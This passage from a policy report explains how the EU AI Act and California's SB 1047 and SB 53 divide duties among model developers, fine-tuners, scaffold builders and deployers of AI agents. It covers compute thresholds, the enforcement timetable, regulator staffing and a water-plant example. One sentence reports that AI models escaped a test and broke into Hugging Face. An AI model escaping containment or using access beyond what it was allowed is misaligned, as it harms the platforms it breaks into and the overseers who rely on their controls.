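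operations used for the modification > ⅓ × operations used to train the original

For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of the original computation, which is at least 33 times too little to reach the threshold. If a company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says those who modify a model become providers (the Act's word for developers who put a model on the market) "only in exceptional circumstances".

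Someone who only adds a scaffold stays far below the one-third threshold, because the count covers computation that changes the weights or otherwise goes into training, and a scaffold uses none. The scaffold also leaves the model unchanged, so the person who adds it is more naturally seen as building a system, even though the threshold is only indicative and a good scaffold can change capabilities significantly.

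The Commission chose this test because it believes the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller changes, including most fine-tuning and scaffolding, and remains responsible for assessing them.

### What officials can enforce now

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. They postponed the rules on high-risk systems and banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Together with the Commission's guidelines, they produce this timetable:

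| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties, for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | From 2 August 2027 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| The new ban on sexual images | Since 2 December 2026 |
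| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in certain regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

The rules on the model, the expensive part, are therefore enforceable now, while most rules on dangerous finished products are at least a year away. One rule on finished agents already applies, and according to Mayer Brown it requires an agent that deals with people to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. That may help someone bargaining with a company's agent, but a hacker will ignore it.

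The Commission can demand information from a developer, test its model, order it to withdraw the model, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it has few people to do this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers began. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

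Officials also depend on what developers tell them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, according to Gao's (高雅, 2026) article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

### California's two bills

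The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have placed duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered these models' "derivatives", which included an unmodified copy, a copy with limited fine-tuning and a copy "combined with other software". A covered model running in any scaffold would therefore have been a derivative. The bill also counted giving a model access to tools as a modification.

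Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol detailing how its tests would assess the risks from modifications. It would have had to take reasonable care to stop derivatives from causing a critical harm, such as at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm. It also could not have passed its liability on to customers by contract.

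For a violation that caused harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

When a model was combined with other software, the bill did not hold the developer responsible if the model "did not materially contribute" to the other software's ability to cause the harm. The 2025 espionage campaign shows how hard that could be to decide. Anthropic's estimate of its model's share of the work suggests a material contribution, but a developer's lawyers would have pointed to Mitrokotsa's comparison with existing scripts.

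Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*), so no court ever had to interpret these clauses. The commentator thezvi had argued in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill's main addition to existing law was transparency.

SB 53, a narrower law that California enacted in September 2025, mostly kept that part. Large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 53 has no list of derivatives and doesn't ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer can therefore largely decide for itself how thoroughly to test its models with scaffolds, but the public can see what it has promised.

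### Can a developer foresee what others will build?

Developers can fairly object that they can't test every combination of tools, scaffold and instructions. If an agent has access to 200 tools, there are more than 1.3 million ways to choose three of them, even with the same scaffold and instructions. People will also write new tools and scaffolds after the model's release. A developer that had to answer for all of them might decide not to publish weights.

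The Code covers only what a developer can reasonably foresee, and SB 1047 required only reasonable care. A developer can test the cheap combinations, which are also the ones most people could build. It could run its model in a bare loop such as mini-SWE-agent, in a few popular free scaffolds, and with the usual open-source security programs. For recent models on software work, such tests should reveal most of what an elaborate scaffold would. A long run cost AISI around $10, so 1,000 runs would cost about $10,000 in computing. The testers' salaries would cost more, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of training.

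This reply is good for hacking and programming, where researchers have compared many scaffolds, but weaker for areas such as laboratory work, where a developer may not know which tools a specialist would attach. A well-funded group can also spend months on a scaffold, while the developer's testers may have only 20 days.

Developers also have a reason to test less thoroughly, since a bad result could delay a release. The Code normally requires independent evaluators as well, but a developer that searches for qualified ones and finds none can proceed without them if it allows for the extra uncertainty. The Commission's power to run its own tests is a better safeguard, if the Commission has enough staff to run them.

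### Who is responsible when the parts come from different firms?

EU officials are still working out how the Act applies to agents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in April that it covers them "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*), but the Commission calls its views preliminary. The legal analysis *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that agents raise issues that existing law addresses in principle but that need separate analysis in practice.

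Lawyers and researchers disagree less about whether the Act covers agents than about how to divide the duties. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, from the industry foundation AAIF, argues that companies remain responsible for their agents even when the agents act autonomously. That doesn't settle which company is responsible. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told Yicai that a single clear line is hard to draw, and that the firms supplying the technology and those using it have to share responsibility.

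In *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr proposes assigning responsibility to whoever is best placed to manage the risk, and suggests voluntary template contracts to help firms share information. The AI Office was still writing its guidelines on these questions in June 2026, when CERRE published *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*.

Mayer Brown explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, a finished system counts as high-risk if a company presents it as broadly useful and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* adds that the draft covers agents that coordinate a series of linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A company therefore couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a job among several harmless-looking agents.

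Suppose five parties contribute to an agent that runs a water-treatment plant in France. The table shows their likely duties under the Act today.

| Party | Contribution | Duties in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | A closed model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, which customers use online | All the duties for models with systemic risk |
| Brazilian programmer | A free, open-source scaffold | Probably none |
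| Polish company | A tool that lets software adjust pumps and valves | Probably none |
| French company | Combines the three and sells the agent under its own name | Few; the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| Water company | Uses the agent | Few; the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |

One weekend the agent misreads a sensor and stops adding chlorine. If the American developer has signed the Code, it has to report a serious and irreversible disruption of the plant within two days of learning that its model was involved. If it knew that similar models were already running factories or power stations, it should have tested its own with comparable tools. If this was the first such agent, the developer could plausibly say that nobody had foreseen one.

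The French company was in a much better position to prevent the accident. It chose the parts, knew what the agent would control and could have required a person to approve any change to the chlorine. Under Schnurr's principle, most of the responsibility would fall on it. But its high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, and the amendments exempt systems already in service on that date unless their design later changes significantly. If the company sells the agent before then, those duties may never apply to it. For now, the Act requires only the party furthest from the plant to assess the agent's risks.

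The Polish company's position will change somewhat once the high-risk rules apply. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers of tools and components on the information and help they will give it. The article exempts people who publish free, open-source components other than general-purpose models, so the Brazilian programmer would still have no duties. The people harmed might be able to sue any of the five under other laws, because the Act doesn't settle who pays damages.

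Small changes to this example can change who has which duties. If the French company fine-tuned the model with 10^24 operations, the duties would stay the same, because that is below the threshold of 2 × 10^25. If the American developer had clearly barred distribution and use of its model in the EU, the French company would count as the model's provider, even though it had added only a scaffold and a tool. It would then have to assess the systemic risks of a model whose training it knew little about. If the French company had downloaded an open-weight model, that model's developer would still have had to test for uses like this one before release, but might never learn that the plant existed.
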